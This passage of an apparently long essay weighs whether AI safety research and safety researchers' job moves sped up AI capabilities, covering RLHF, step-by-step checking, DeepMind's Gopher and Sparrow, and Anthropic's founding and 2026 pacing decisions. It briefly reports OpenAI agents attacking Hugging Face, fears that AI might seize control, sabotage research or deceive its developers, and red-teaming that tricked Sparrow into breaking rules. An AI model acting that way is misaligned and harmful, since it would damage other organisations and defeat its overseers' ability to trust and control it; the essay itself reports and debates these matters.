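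Ngo writes that he isn't confident that accelerating AI has harmed the world, because judging that would take large-scale reasoning about consequences that he can't do reliably. He is confident, however, that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power.

Several readers thought Ngo's position was inconsistent. One pointed out that the people he criticises already accept that speeding up AI is bad, other things being equal, but believe the benefits of their work outweigh that harm. To show that they reasoned badly by their own standards, Ngo would have to weigh the harm against those benefits. He replied that he was instead judging the quality of their arguments, and gave as an example that the original version of Christiano's defence of RLHF didn't mention ChatGPT. The omission is odd in a post from January 2023, but it is weak evidence about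 decisions Christiano made in 2017.

The most detailed reply came from Sam Marks, who leads the team at Anthropic that works on supervising models more capable than their supervisors. As he read the history, he repeatedly agreed with Christiano's choices, so he thought he should change his own career if those choices had made things worse. He doubted that they had, because today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. Marks thinks safety researchers probably deserve some of the credit, and that Ngo assumed without argument that their work had almost no benefit. He also defended starting with RLHF as ordinary good science, since nobody could tell whether debate added anything without a simple method to compare it with.

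Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of that to luck. Neither offered a way to tell luck from good work, which is hard to devise.

One reply did change Ngo's mind a little. A reader showed him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, usually a severe critic of this kind of research, had praised OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper when it came out. Yudkowsky explained that he liked that the team had the foresight to ask whether the method would break under pressure, and then measured how much it did. Ngo called this surprising and said it moved him towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

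### Checking reasoning step by step

Process supervision is another candidate for the same pattern. Most training for mathematics rewards a model for a correct final answer. In process supervision, people mark each step of the working, and the model learns from those marks. OpenAI tested the idea in a May 2023 paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using about 800,000 marks. A reward model trained on steps picked out correct solutions to 78 per cent of a set of competition problems, against 72 per cent for one trained on final answers. The paper also claimed that the method has a safety benefit because it rewards reasoning that people have checked and approved.

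Sixteen months later OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's published credits for the model list at least four of the ten people who wrote the paper on step-by-step checking as foundational contributors: Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever.

It is a much weaker case than RLHF. Cobbe and Kosaraju had worked on models that solve school mathematics problems since at least 2021, and making a model better at mathematics is capabilities research on most definitions. Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, was also an author, but the project looks more like capabilities work with a safety benefit than safety work with a capabilities benefit. If roles are classified by their stated purpose, it isn't clear that any of the four left a safety role.

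The overlap in names also does not show that o1 uses the method. OpenAI has said that it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, but has not published the recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the recipe for its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek mostly rewarded correct final answers, and listed step-by-step reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The researchers may have brought general skill at training models to reason rather than this particular technique.

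### Automated alignment research

The newest case, still under way, is automated alignment research, which means getting AI systems to do alignment research. Ngo says Anthropic has pushed hard towards it over the past year. He considers it extremely similar to making models better at capabilities research, and suggests that if such a programme had existed a few years ago, it could easily have invented reasoning models.

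Marks, writing as an insider, described the plan: each generation of AI has to be safe enough not to seize control or sabotage the work, and capable enough to help make the next generation safe. This requires capable AI research assistants, and an assistant that can design experiments, write code and interpret results for an alignment team could do the same for a pretraining team.

Supporters hope that safety research requires meaningfully different skills from capabilities research. Marks expects much of the safety work to consist of tasks that can't be scored automatically, such as investigating an incident and writing a broadly accurate report on it. Models have improved faster at tasks with a checkable result, so training them on tasks without one might help safety more than it helps an engineer trying to make a training run faster. But capabilities researchers also routinely work on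 questions with no automatic score, such as which experiment to run next. The commenter who had objected to WebGPT calls the case for improving models at conceptual research very tenuous and wishes people would stop trying to do it.

Marks has also been publishing less. One reason is that some of his work makes models more commercially valuable, so publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who want to win the commercial race. He does this work himself and the admission is against his own interest, so the work very likely has some benefit to capabilities. Neither he nor Ngo measures how much. A lab could do so fairly easily by training a model to help with alignment research and then testing whether it had improved more at that or at ordinary machine-learning engineering.

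### Whether someone else would have done it

The dispute about harm depends entirely on when a company would have had a method if safety researchers hadn't developed it. A case history can't show that, though it can establish that safety researchers developed the method and that the company used it.

Christiano thinks someone else would probably have developed RLHF. In his view, Schulman's team built ChatGPT and would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also had safety motives and might have listened to an argument against RLHF. He wanted an example of an RLHF team at a company with no connection to safety. There was no obvious example, since the teams behind Sparrow at DeepMind and the first assistants at Anthropic also described their work as alignment.

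Both men could be right, because they were considering different counterfactuals. Christiano's estimate of a few days is for one person, while the commenter's upper limit of two to four years is for a whole community refusing to work on capabilities or join AI companies. Suppose three teams could each have developed RLHF within a few months of one another. One team stopping would have changed almost nothing, since the other two would have carried on. If all three had stopped, the delay might have been years, so adding up the individual estimates would not give the figure for the group.

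The same test has to apply to the benefits. If RLHF was bound to arrive at about the same time anyway, then so was most of the safety research it made possible. When a reader raised this, Christiano replied that doing things sooner and differently still matters, which is reasonable but also applies to the harm.

Ideas that people withheld are the closest thing to a control group for these cases. Ngo says that the researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning, more than a year before it became mainstream, but didn't publicise it widely for fear of speeding up AI. A commenter had also pressed EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, to keep quiet about it. Others found the technique anyway. The silence may have delayed its spread by some months or not at all, and the commenter isn't sure it made any difference.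 RLHF would probably have taken longer to rediscover, because it required several years of work by a team and a lot of infrastructure, whereas anyone with access to a model could stumble on chain-of-thought prompting.

Histories like these rarely include ideas that researchers chose to withhold. Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed several ways to get more out of language models at a retreat in early 2023, decided that these ideas would mainly advance capabilities, and wrote none of them up. Kulveit says a group gets roughly no credit for withholding ideas, and that his had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

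Failed projects are missing for a different reason. Nobody looks for the origins of a technique that no product uses. RLHF, WebGPT and the scaling of GPT-3 attract attention because of what came after them. To learn how often safety research becomes a core technique, someone would have to list every project that OpenAI's safety staff began between 2017 and 2022, including failed ones, and count how many ended up in a product.

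## Case histories of safety researchers who changed company

Within OpenAI, RLHF went from a safety team to a product without anyone having to change employer. Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind is the best-documented case of a safety researcher carrying knowledge to a rival. DeepMind's work after he joined included its first large language model. A count of moves between safety and capabilities roles would leave Irving out because he went from one safety role to another.

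### What Irving brought to DeepMind

Geoffrey Irving worked on computational physics and geometry at Pixar and elsewhere, then co-led a Google Brain project on proving theorems with neural networks, according to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*. He then led the Reflection Team at OpenAI, which worked on safety. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) says he spent two years at OpenAI. He joined in the summer of 2017, so he must have left in about 2019. He later led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind.

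Sebastian Mallaby describes Irving's arrival at DeepMind in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about the company and its co-founder Demis Hassabis. *What just happened?* quotes the passage at length. Irving knew that OpenAI had built, but not released, models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Mallaby writes that Irving could not say so explicitly. His message to his new colleagues was that they needed to do better, and they knew he had seen the leading work from the inside.

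Irving also brought an argument to DeepMind. Hassabis doubted that a system could become intelligent by reading, because of what he called the grounding problem. Words are symbols, and a system that has never acted in the world has nothing to connect them to. His business plan for DeepMind had listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among influential mistakes. In an excerpt from *The Infinity Machine* published in UX Magazine, he picks up a glass and asks whether anyone could learn from Wikipedia alone that it would smash if he dropped it.

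Irving had written a paper called "Language Is Enough" at OpenAI, and Mallaby says Irving reproduced it for his new colleagues. "Language Is Enough" argued that people write from experience, so their text already contains much of what they have learned by acting in the world. That would make the grounding problem smaller than Hassabis thought.

Hassabis later told Mallaby that he had misjudged this, and that language is "more inherently grounded than we thought". Irving located the grounding in the text, while Hassabis also credited the people whom companies pay to test models and give feedback. On his account, RLHF gives a chatbot some of its grounding as well as making it polite.

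Hassabis had a second doubt, which Irving's argument did not address. He had assumed that human behaviour was so varied that describing it might take around 10^50 bits. The internet holds roughly 14 trillion words, or about 10^13, so he would have expected a model trained on all of them to be hopeless. The only way to settle the question was to train a very large model and look at the result.

### Gopher and Sparrow

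In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced it, lists Rae as first author and Irving as last. The paper describes models of several sizes and reports that the largest, with 280 billion parameters, beat the best earlier results on 100 of the 124 tasks where a comparison was possible. Fortune (2021) noted that Gopher was larger than GPT-3. Gopher was clearly more accurate than existing very large models on specialised subjects such as science and the humanities, but only about equal to them in logic and mathematics.

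Other people then took over the scaling work. In 2022 they published a finding that changed how the whole industry trained models, which was that Gopher and its rivals were too big for the amount of text they had read. A common approximation for the computation used in training is:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens (words or pieces of words)

Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5.0 × 10^23 operations. Its successor, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23. Chinchilla did better on most tests with a similar amount of training compute, and because it was a quarter of the size, it also took less compute to run. This was capabilities research, and it grew out of a project that a safety researcher had helped to start.

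Irving later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot built on Chinchilla. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes the two kinds of human feedback used to train it. Some raters chose the best of several replies, as in ordinary RLHF. Others tried to trick the model into breaking one of 23 rules, such as a ban on giving medical advice, and their judgements were used to train a second model to recognise violations. Reinforcement learning then used both signals. Sparrow could also search Google. Raters found its answers to factual questions plausible and supported by evidence 78 per cent of the time, and people who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8 per cent of the time.

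The paper came out in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. According to Ngo, the work was important for the later development of Gemini. Hassabis had expected it to fail because the method seemed too easy. He said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

DeepMind had worked on RLHF before Irving joined. Its researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper on the method, and Ngo recalls using it there in 2019, with Jan Leike and Miljan Martic, on characters that followed spoken-style instructions in virtual worlds. But DeepMind lacked a large language model to apply it to and a senior person convinced that one was worth building.

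### Whether DeepMind would have got there anyway

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind at the time, says Irving's arrival prompted the company's first real push towards large language models. The most senior scientists had strong views about which algorithms mattered, and they paid little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2. One team was building Gaia, a huge virtual world in which agents were supposed to develop intelligence by hunting and eating one another, but nothing seems to have come of it.

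Ngo also recalls that the only people at DeepMind doing anything related to language in 2018 and 2019 were working in game-like environments. This is probably an overstatement. A 2020 recruitment flyer describes language as "at the core" of DeepMind's research and lists a Language Team working on subjects including translation, question answering and dialogue. A team that broad is unlikely to have formed within a few months.

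But the flyer doesn't show that the team was about to build a rival to GPT-3. *Deep Learning for Language Understanding* (Hill, 2020), a set of lecture slides, covers the transformer and BERT, Google's influential 2018 language model. The DeepMind work it presents is about an agent that learns language by acting in its surroundings. DeepMind's researchers plainly understood the technology, but they were using it to pursue Hassabis's idea of grounding. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay by a former employee, likewise assumes that the company had the skill and the money.

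GPT-3 is the main rival explanation. OpenAI published its results in May 2020, and anyone at DeepMind could read them. Rosa Del Mar's *Competition Overrides Safety And Undermines Single Actor Governance* (2026), a brief summary of an interview with Mallaby, reports that he said GPT-3 forced Hassabis to reassess his strategy. A brief summary is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible and doesn't contradict the passage about Irving. Irving could have persuaded colleagues to begin, and Hassabis could have decided to fund something much bigger because of GPT-3.

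Knowing the order of events would help separate the two influences, but Ngo says only that Gopher started in 2020. If Irving and Rae began before May, when GPT-3 was published, GPT-3 can't have been the reason. The Gopher paper dates the main training run to November and December 2020, which leaves about six months after GPT-3 for preparation. That is quick for a first attempt at this scale, which suggests that some of the groundwork already existed.

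Meta is a rough guide to how long DeepMind might have taken without Irving. Meta was also rich and good at AI research, and it finished training its own model of GPT-3's size in January 2022, about a year after Gopher. At Meta's pace, DeepMind would have finished Gopher about a year later. Meta had different priorities and hardware, but the comparison still makes a delay of several months to a year more believable than no delay or a delay of many years.

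The secret itself was probably worth less than that. In February 2020, within months of Irving's move, Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters, more than eleven times the size of GPT-2, so it was public knowledge that a company could train a model that large. Irving's conviction that DeepMind should build one, and his experience of training language models with human feedback, remained useful for longer.

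Speeding up DeepMind may also have had a benefit. Ngo remembers people arguing that language models were a safer route to general AI than the reinforcement-learning agents DeepMind favoured. He thinks this was mostly rationalisation, since anyone who feared reinforcement learning should not have pioneered RLHF. That inference is shaky, because adjusting a model that has already learned from human writing is different from training an agent from scratch in a world where it survives by eating others. A person could consistently fear the second more than the first.

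### Irving's later moves

In December 2023, Irving decided to leave Google DeepMind for the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's chair announced the appointment in February 2024 in a progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), and Irving started in April.

Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he joined because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and because too few senior technical people were helping governments and companies to coordinate. He gave much the same reasons in TIME's profile of him, *Geoffrey Irving*. He also wrote that safety work inside labs "speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He thought the arguments that its benefits outweigh this were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". His statement is general and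 doesn't mention Gopher or Sparrow, but few people are better placed to judge, and it matches what Ngo says about him.

In a later post, *Reflections on AISI*, Irving announced that he was leaving the institute to return to the San Francisco area for family reasons and would start a non-profit for alignment research. He had once believed that most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, where he would have access to the newest models. He now calls that "a bad take", and says that safety research at the companies stays within a fairly narrow range partly because of some groupthink.

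He brought knowledge from the labs into government. Within days of arriving, he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024. He then helped set up a team on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

### Jan Leike

Jan Leike has worked on alignment at three frontier labs. At DeepMind he co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback and proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to help judge a more capable system. Ngo remembers a 2019 talk in which Leike told DeepMind's safety team that general AI might be about six years away. Almost nobody there apart from the co-founder Shane Legg was sympathetic to this view.

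Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021 and took over the alignment team that Paul Christiano had led. OpenAI already used RLHF and believed in scaling, so he probably brought his new colleagues fewer new ideas than Irving had brought his. In July 2023, he and Ilya Sutskever began jointly leading a new Superalignment team, whose main aim was to build an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far.

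Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month he joined Anthropic, where he said he would lead work on supervising stronger models and on automated alignment research.

Leike's research agenda is the clearest thing he brought to Anthropic. Ngo, a former colleague, expects that Leike has played a significant part in Anthropic's push to automate alignment research, because Leike had advocated it for years. This is an informed guess rather than a record of who proposed what, and Anthropic might well have gone in this direction without him.

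By job title and stated purpose, Leike has never left safety, but his work has uses beyond it. He was a senior author on the InstructGPT paper, and if automated alignment research also produces good automated capabilities researchers, he could influence AI progress more than most people who have spent their careers in pretraining.

### John Schulman

John Schulman's career is harder to classify. He was at OpenAI from the beginning and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper. But he worked mainly on reinforcement learning and developed PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI later used for RLHF. He then helped lead post-training. When Leike resigned, OpenAI also put Schulman in charge of alignment research.

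He held that position for less than three months. In August 2024 he announced on X that he was joining Anthropic to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said his departure was not due to a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. His reasons were quite different from Leike's, although news reports often listed the two departures together.

Schulman left Anthropic in February 2025, after about six months, saying he had found another opportunity very compelling. Later that month Thinking Machines Lab introduced him as its chief scientist. In September he published a detailed study of a way to fine-tune large models with less compute, and the company soon released a product for doing so. The job's main purpose makes it a capabilities role, although the company says it also wants to contribute to safety.

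Between May 2024 and February 2025, Schulman took on a safety role, moved to another one and left for a capabilities role. His post-training skills would have been useful in all three jobs. An annual survey of his job could have missed his six months at Anthropic. There is no public record of what Anthropic learned from him in that time, or what he learned there.

### Other moves in 2025 and 2026

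Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and led much of its engineering, moved at best partly from capabilities work to safety. In August 2025 he announced that he was leaving to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research and back start-ups. He became a funder of safety work rather than a safety researcher, and some of those start-ups may advance capabilities.

Two well-publicized moves between companies in early 2026 were from one safety role to another. The Verge reported in January that Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in distress, had joined Anthropic's alignment team. In February, Sam Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro of Anthropic would become OpenAI's head of preparedness, who leads its preparations for severe risks from new models.

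| Person | Move | Role before and after | What is documented to have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | OpenAI to DeepMind, about 2019 | Safety to safety | The case for language models, and awareness of how far OpenAI had got |
| Irving | Google DeepMind to AISI, 2024 | Safety to safety (government) | Technical advice on the Seoul Commitments, and work on safety cases |
| Leike | DeepMind to OpenAI, 2021 | Safety to safety | Ideas for supervising stronger models |
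| Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2024 | Safety to safety | The plan to automate alignment research |
| Schulman | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2024 | Both to safety | Nothing specific |
| Schulman | Anthropic to Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Safety to capabilities | Expertise in post-training, visible in published work |
| Babuschkin | xAI to his own investment firm, 2025 | Capabilities to funding, partly of safety | Nothing specific |
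| Vallone | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2026 | Safety to safety | Nothing specific |
| Scandinaro | Anthropic to OpenAI, 2026 | Safety to safety | Nothing specific |

Only one of these nine moves was clearly from safety to capabilities. Irving's first move has the best evidence of an effect on capabilities, but it was from one safety role to another. The table can't show how common either kind of move is, because it includes only moves that someone wrote about.

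### How cases become known

Irving's story is public largely because Mallaby spent almost three years interviewing Hassabis and because Ngo happened to work at both companies. Their accounts aren't independent, since Ngo relies on Mallaby for the passage about unreleased models. Mallaby's book may also contain errors, since Christiano objects to its account of GPT-2.

Companies influence what information reaches writers like these. A commenter on Ngo's essay, who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018, says the team checked all employees' public statements for possible damage to the company's reputation, as well as for secrets, and aimed for good publicity or none. An account of how a recruit from a rival had changed the company's direction would have had little chance of approval at the time.

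People who leave in protest have a reason to explain why, and journalists have a reason to report it. Most people who leave for a better salary or a shorter commute don't publish anything. A departure that looks like a protest may also not be one. When a reader gave Ngo credit for leaving OpenAI, he replied that he left mainly because the team he worked with was dissolved, and that he could have stayed with less freedom.

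People who never join a lab are the least visible. Jan Kulveit, whose Prague group withheld its own ideas about language models, gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is widely admired for how he left OpenAI and for his warnings since. Kulveit argues that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo would have refused to join at all, and that hardly anyone would have heard of him. Another commenter added that outsiders usually can't tell someone who turned a lab down from someone who couldn't get hired.

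These filters can badly distort the apparent effect of changing jobs. In an invented example, 210 safety researchers change company, ten of them senior and 200 junior. Five of the senior researchers and ten of the junior ones carry knowledge that makes a real difference. Writers cover eight of the senior moves but only three of the junior ones.

| | Moves | Made a real difference | Written about | Written about and made a difference |
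|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 10 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Junior | 200 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 210 | 15 (7%) | 11 | 5 (45%) |

Someone who read all eleven of the famous stories would conclude that nearly half of such moves matter, when the true figure is one in fourteen. They would also miss ten of the fifteen moves that did matter, and junior staff made nine of those ten.

Irving's circumstances were also unusual because he joined a company that had almost unlimited computing power but had neglected the subject he knew best, just before GPT-3 proved him right. If he had made the same case at a company that ignored it, Gopher would not exist and his move would probably not be included here. A new MATS graduate who joins Anthropic's alignment team today is in nearly the opposite position, because dozens of people there already know the same methods.

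## Case histories of safety-motivated founders

In 2021, a group of OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic, a competitor with an alignment team that other researchers could join. Founders can have a larger effect than someone like Irving because a new company raises its own money, recruits its own staff and competes with the old one.

### Who left OpenAI to found Anthropic

| Founder | Work at OpenAI |
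|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice-president of research, who ran the safety team and co-led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice-president of safety and policy |
| Jack Clark | Policy director |
| Jared Kaplan | Part-time researcher, who led the work on scaling laws |
| Sam McCandlish | Co-author of the scaling laws paper |
| Tom Brown | First author of the GPT-3 paper |
| Benjamin Mann | Second author of the GPT-3 paper |
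| Chris Olah | Interpretability researcher |

Most of the technical founders had worked on making models larger. Several of them moved from one capabilities role to another if roles are classified by how the work is used, though their stated purpose was to start a safety project. Lawfare says Dario Amodei left OpenAI because he feared it wasn't taking the downsides of AI seriously enough. Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Amodei himself said he wanted to build safer and more trusted models.

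Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* gives a fuller account. Several members of the group had complained to board members about Sam Altman's handling of the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3. They believed he had let dissenters think they had a say until it was too late to change course. Hao accepts that the split was about safety but says it was also about power, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed.

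The scaling laws from their own research implied that each new generation of models would cost far more to train, and one person who left told Hao that this gave them a limited time to start a competitor. The group therefore seems to have planned from the beginning to train frontier models, rather than deciding to do so later under commercial pressure.

### Building an assistant in order to study it

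Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), describes an attempt to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. It argues that most alignment research had dealt with specialised systems, small parts of the problem or pure theory. Researchers had an excuse for this until large language models appeared, because they had no general and highly capable AI to study.

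*What just happened?* points out that Anthropic was inventing a general assistant so that it would have something to make safe, rather than making existing assistants safer. Ngo finds it absurd that the company described building Claude's predecessor as tackling alignment directly.

He is right about what the paper did, but this doesn't make the research worthless. Measuring how often an assistant misleads its users requires an assistant to test. In 2021 few were available, and outsiders could not retrain GPT-3 as they liked. The argument for building one's own has since weakened, if Kidd is right that openly available models now suit most interpretability work.

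Anthropic's next papers followed the same course. A 2022 paper on training the assistant with RLHF closely resembled OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. Later that year the company introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces much of the human feedback with feedback from a model:

1. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle and revises it. It then learns to imitate the revised answers.
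2. A model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. These choices train a reward model, which reinforcement learning uses as in ordinary RLHF.

The method lets a company state its rules openly and change them without hiring people to label thousands of answers. It also makes post-training cheaper, which helps any company selling an assistant. Ngo objects that Anthropic increasingly handed the checking to AI systems when it should have been designing ways for people to verify what those systems do. He suspects that the company now relies on AI help too widely to keep track of whether its models are deceiving it. But he praises Olah's early interpretability research and a paper on how well language models can judge whether their own answers are right.

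### Holding Claude back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In March 2023 Anthropic said it had started deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. Ngo, who criticises most of Anthropic's strategy, credits the company for not releasing its model first.

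The decision resembles a plan that had failed at OpenAI. According to Hao, Amodei argued there for scaling language models as fast as possible but not releasing them immediately. But he didn't control releases, and OpenAI offered GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. At Anthropic, the founders could both scale models quickly and delay their release.

The delay was useful for six to eight months at most, until ChatGPT's release. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the investment boom might have started a few months earlier, with Anthropic as its main beneficiary. The founders gave up a large commercial opportunity, which anyone who argues that safety never affected their choices has to explain. But one company's restraint can delay a product only until a competitor releases something similar.

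### Anthropic's place at the frontier

In the same March 2023 statement, Anthropic said it generally did not publish capabilities work because it did not want to speed up progress. A month later, TechCrunch obtained an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. The company expected to spend $1 billion over 18 months and to use about 10^25 operations in training, roughly 17 times as many as DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

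These two documents don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can build a stronger model without publishing how, but competitors can still see what the product does. In 2023 Anthropic offered a model that could process about 75,000 words at once, far more than ChatGPT could. In October 2024 it became the first of the leading companies to release a model that operated a computer by itself, though the early version worked poorly.

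Anthropic is now among the leading AI companies. According to its *Announcements* page, it introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and began presenting its shares to investors the next day. It went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the initial public offering as the largest on record. The Romanian news site HotNews.ro, in *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară*, reports that the company was worth about $2 trillion on the first day of trading and about $1.3 trillion later.

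### The case that Anthropic sped up the race

Anthropic's chief executive supports part of the critics' case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says there is a "real tension" in the company's strategy. He writes that a leading company has more influence over its rivals, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tension, but that its record supports the overall strategy.

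A strong competitor can speed up AI by giving rivals a reason to release models sooner, showing them which products customers will buy, and attracting investors who might otherwise have put their money outside AI. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and the share sale brought in ten times as much. Some of this money would have gone to other AI companies, so Anthropic added less than the full amount to the field's funding.

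Hao thinks Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI more in style than in substance, since it also pursued scale and became secretive. Ngo says Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI, where he led the scaling of GPT-3, did a lot to create the race that Anthropic now claims to make safer. This is a fair criticism of Amodei's record, but it doesn't show whether founding Anthropic was a mistake, because GPT-3 already existed when he made that decision.

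Anthropic's founding may have slowed OpenAI at first. Anthropic started with people who already worked on frontier models, and OpenAI lost its research chief and the GPT-3 paper's first two authors. The number of skilled people had not changed, so any acceleration in 2021 would have had to come from the new company's money and independence. That argument weakens as Anthropic grows. By 2026 most of its staff had never worked at OpenAI, and a customer who disliked one company's prices or models could switch to the other.

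### The case that Anthropic made AI safer

In a public defence quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic calls itself "a calculated bet", arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The argument depends largely on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. Hao's reporting casts doubt on that premise for the years before ChatGPT, when few executives outside OpenAI would put unlimited money into scaling. It was much more plausible by 2023, partly because of what Anthropic's founders had done at OpenAI.

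Amodei says Anthropic helps through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good practices to compete. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no names or numbers, so an outsider can't check how often this happens.

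The public record contains some plausible cases. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing models with certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, but the testing group now called METR had been promoting the idea to several companies, and governments were starting to ask for similar promises.

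In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman called this a good idea and said OpenAI would do the same. He also said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. OpenAI had its own reasons to accept more scrutiny, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two months earlier. Anthropic probably affected the timing and form of OpenAI's promise, but OpenAI might have promised something anyway.

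Anthropic has asked for laws requiring developers to assess risks, but in 2024 it lobbied to narrow parts of SB 1047, a California safety bill that many safety researchers supported. The company's defenders thought it was trying to make the bill workable, while critics thought it was reducing its own accountability.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026) assesses the company's progress on its five goals. Two concern safety directly: solving the technical problems, and making safety a universal practice supported by law. According to the report, security staff used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. If the figure is right, this is a substantial benefit that required a very capable model. Attackers with an equally capable model could also find flaws to exploit, so the benefit depends on defenders finding and repairing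 them first.

Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. This point deserves more attention from critics and defenders. If a company one generation behind the best could have had most of the same influence, Anthropic could have kept much of the benefit while putting less pressure on its rivals, but staying behind would have defeated the purpose if companies copy only the leader. Neither Amodei nor his critics offer a way to measure how much influence a company loses by not leading.

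### Changes of policy in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company dropped its promise to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This weakened the best-known example of the Race to the Top, and competitors that copy a company's safety commitments may also follow when it weakens them.

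In August the company slowed some of its work anyway, halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing some of its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding as it goes along.

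In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He proposed first placing external evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

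Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in a significant way, so he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He says today's models would give researchers plenty to do with an extra year or two. Anthropic's first paper similarly argued that researchers need a capable system before they can study its faults. By this reasoning, the best time to slow down is always soon after someone has built the dangerous system. The argument also leaves out other uses for a delay in 2023, such as passing laws or agreeing on common tests.

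On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no specific incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Amodei wants laws that limit the speed of AI self-improvement and require outside testing. He still opposes a full stop, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

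Six weeks is short compared with the one or two years he hopes for. Gaining a year would take nearly nine such delays, and other companies would move ahead unless they matched them. Still, the delay has a cost for a company that had just sold shares to the public, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic's talk of safety is only marketing.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay would also move more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to projects focused on alignment. That is more than twice the number of MATS alumni in capabilities roles, based on the 8 to 1 ratio. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic in March, so a permanent transfer of this size might nearly double the total. If the employees return to their old teams after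 six weeks, the transfer would amount to about 12 person-years of work.

### Mechanize

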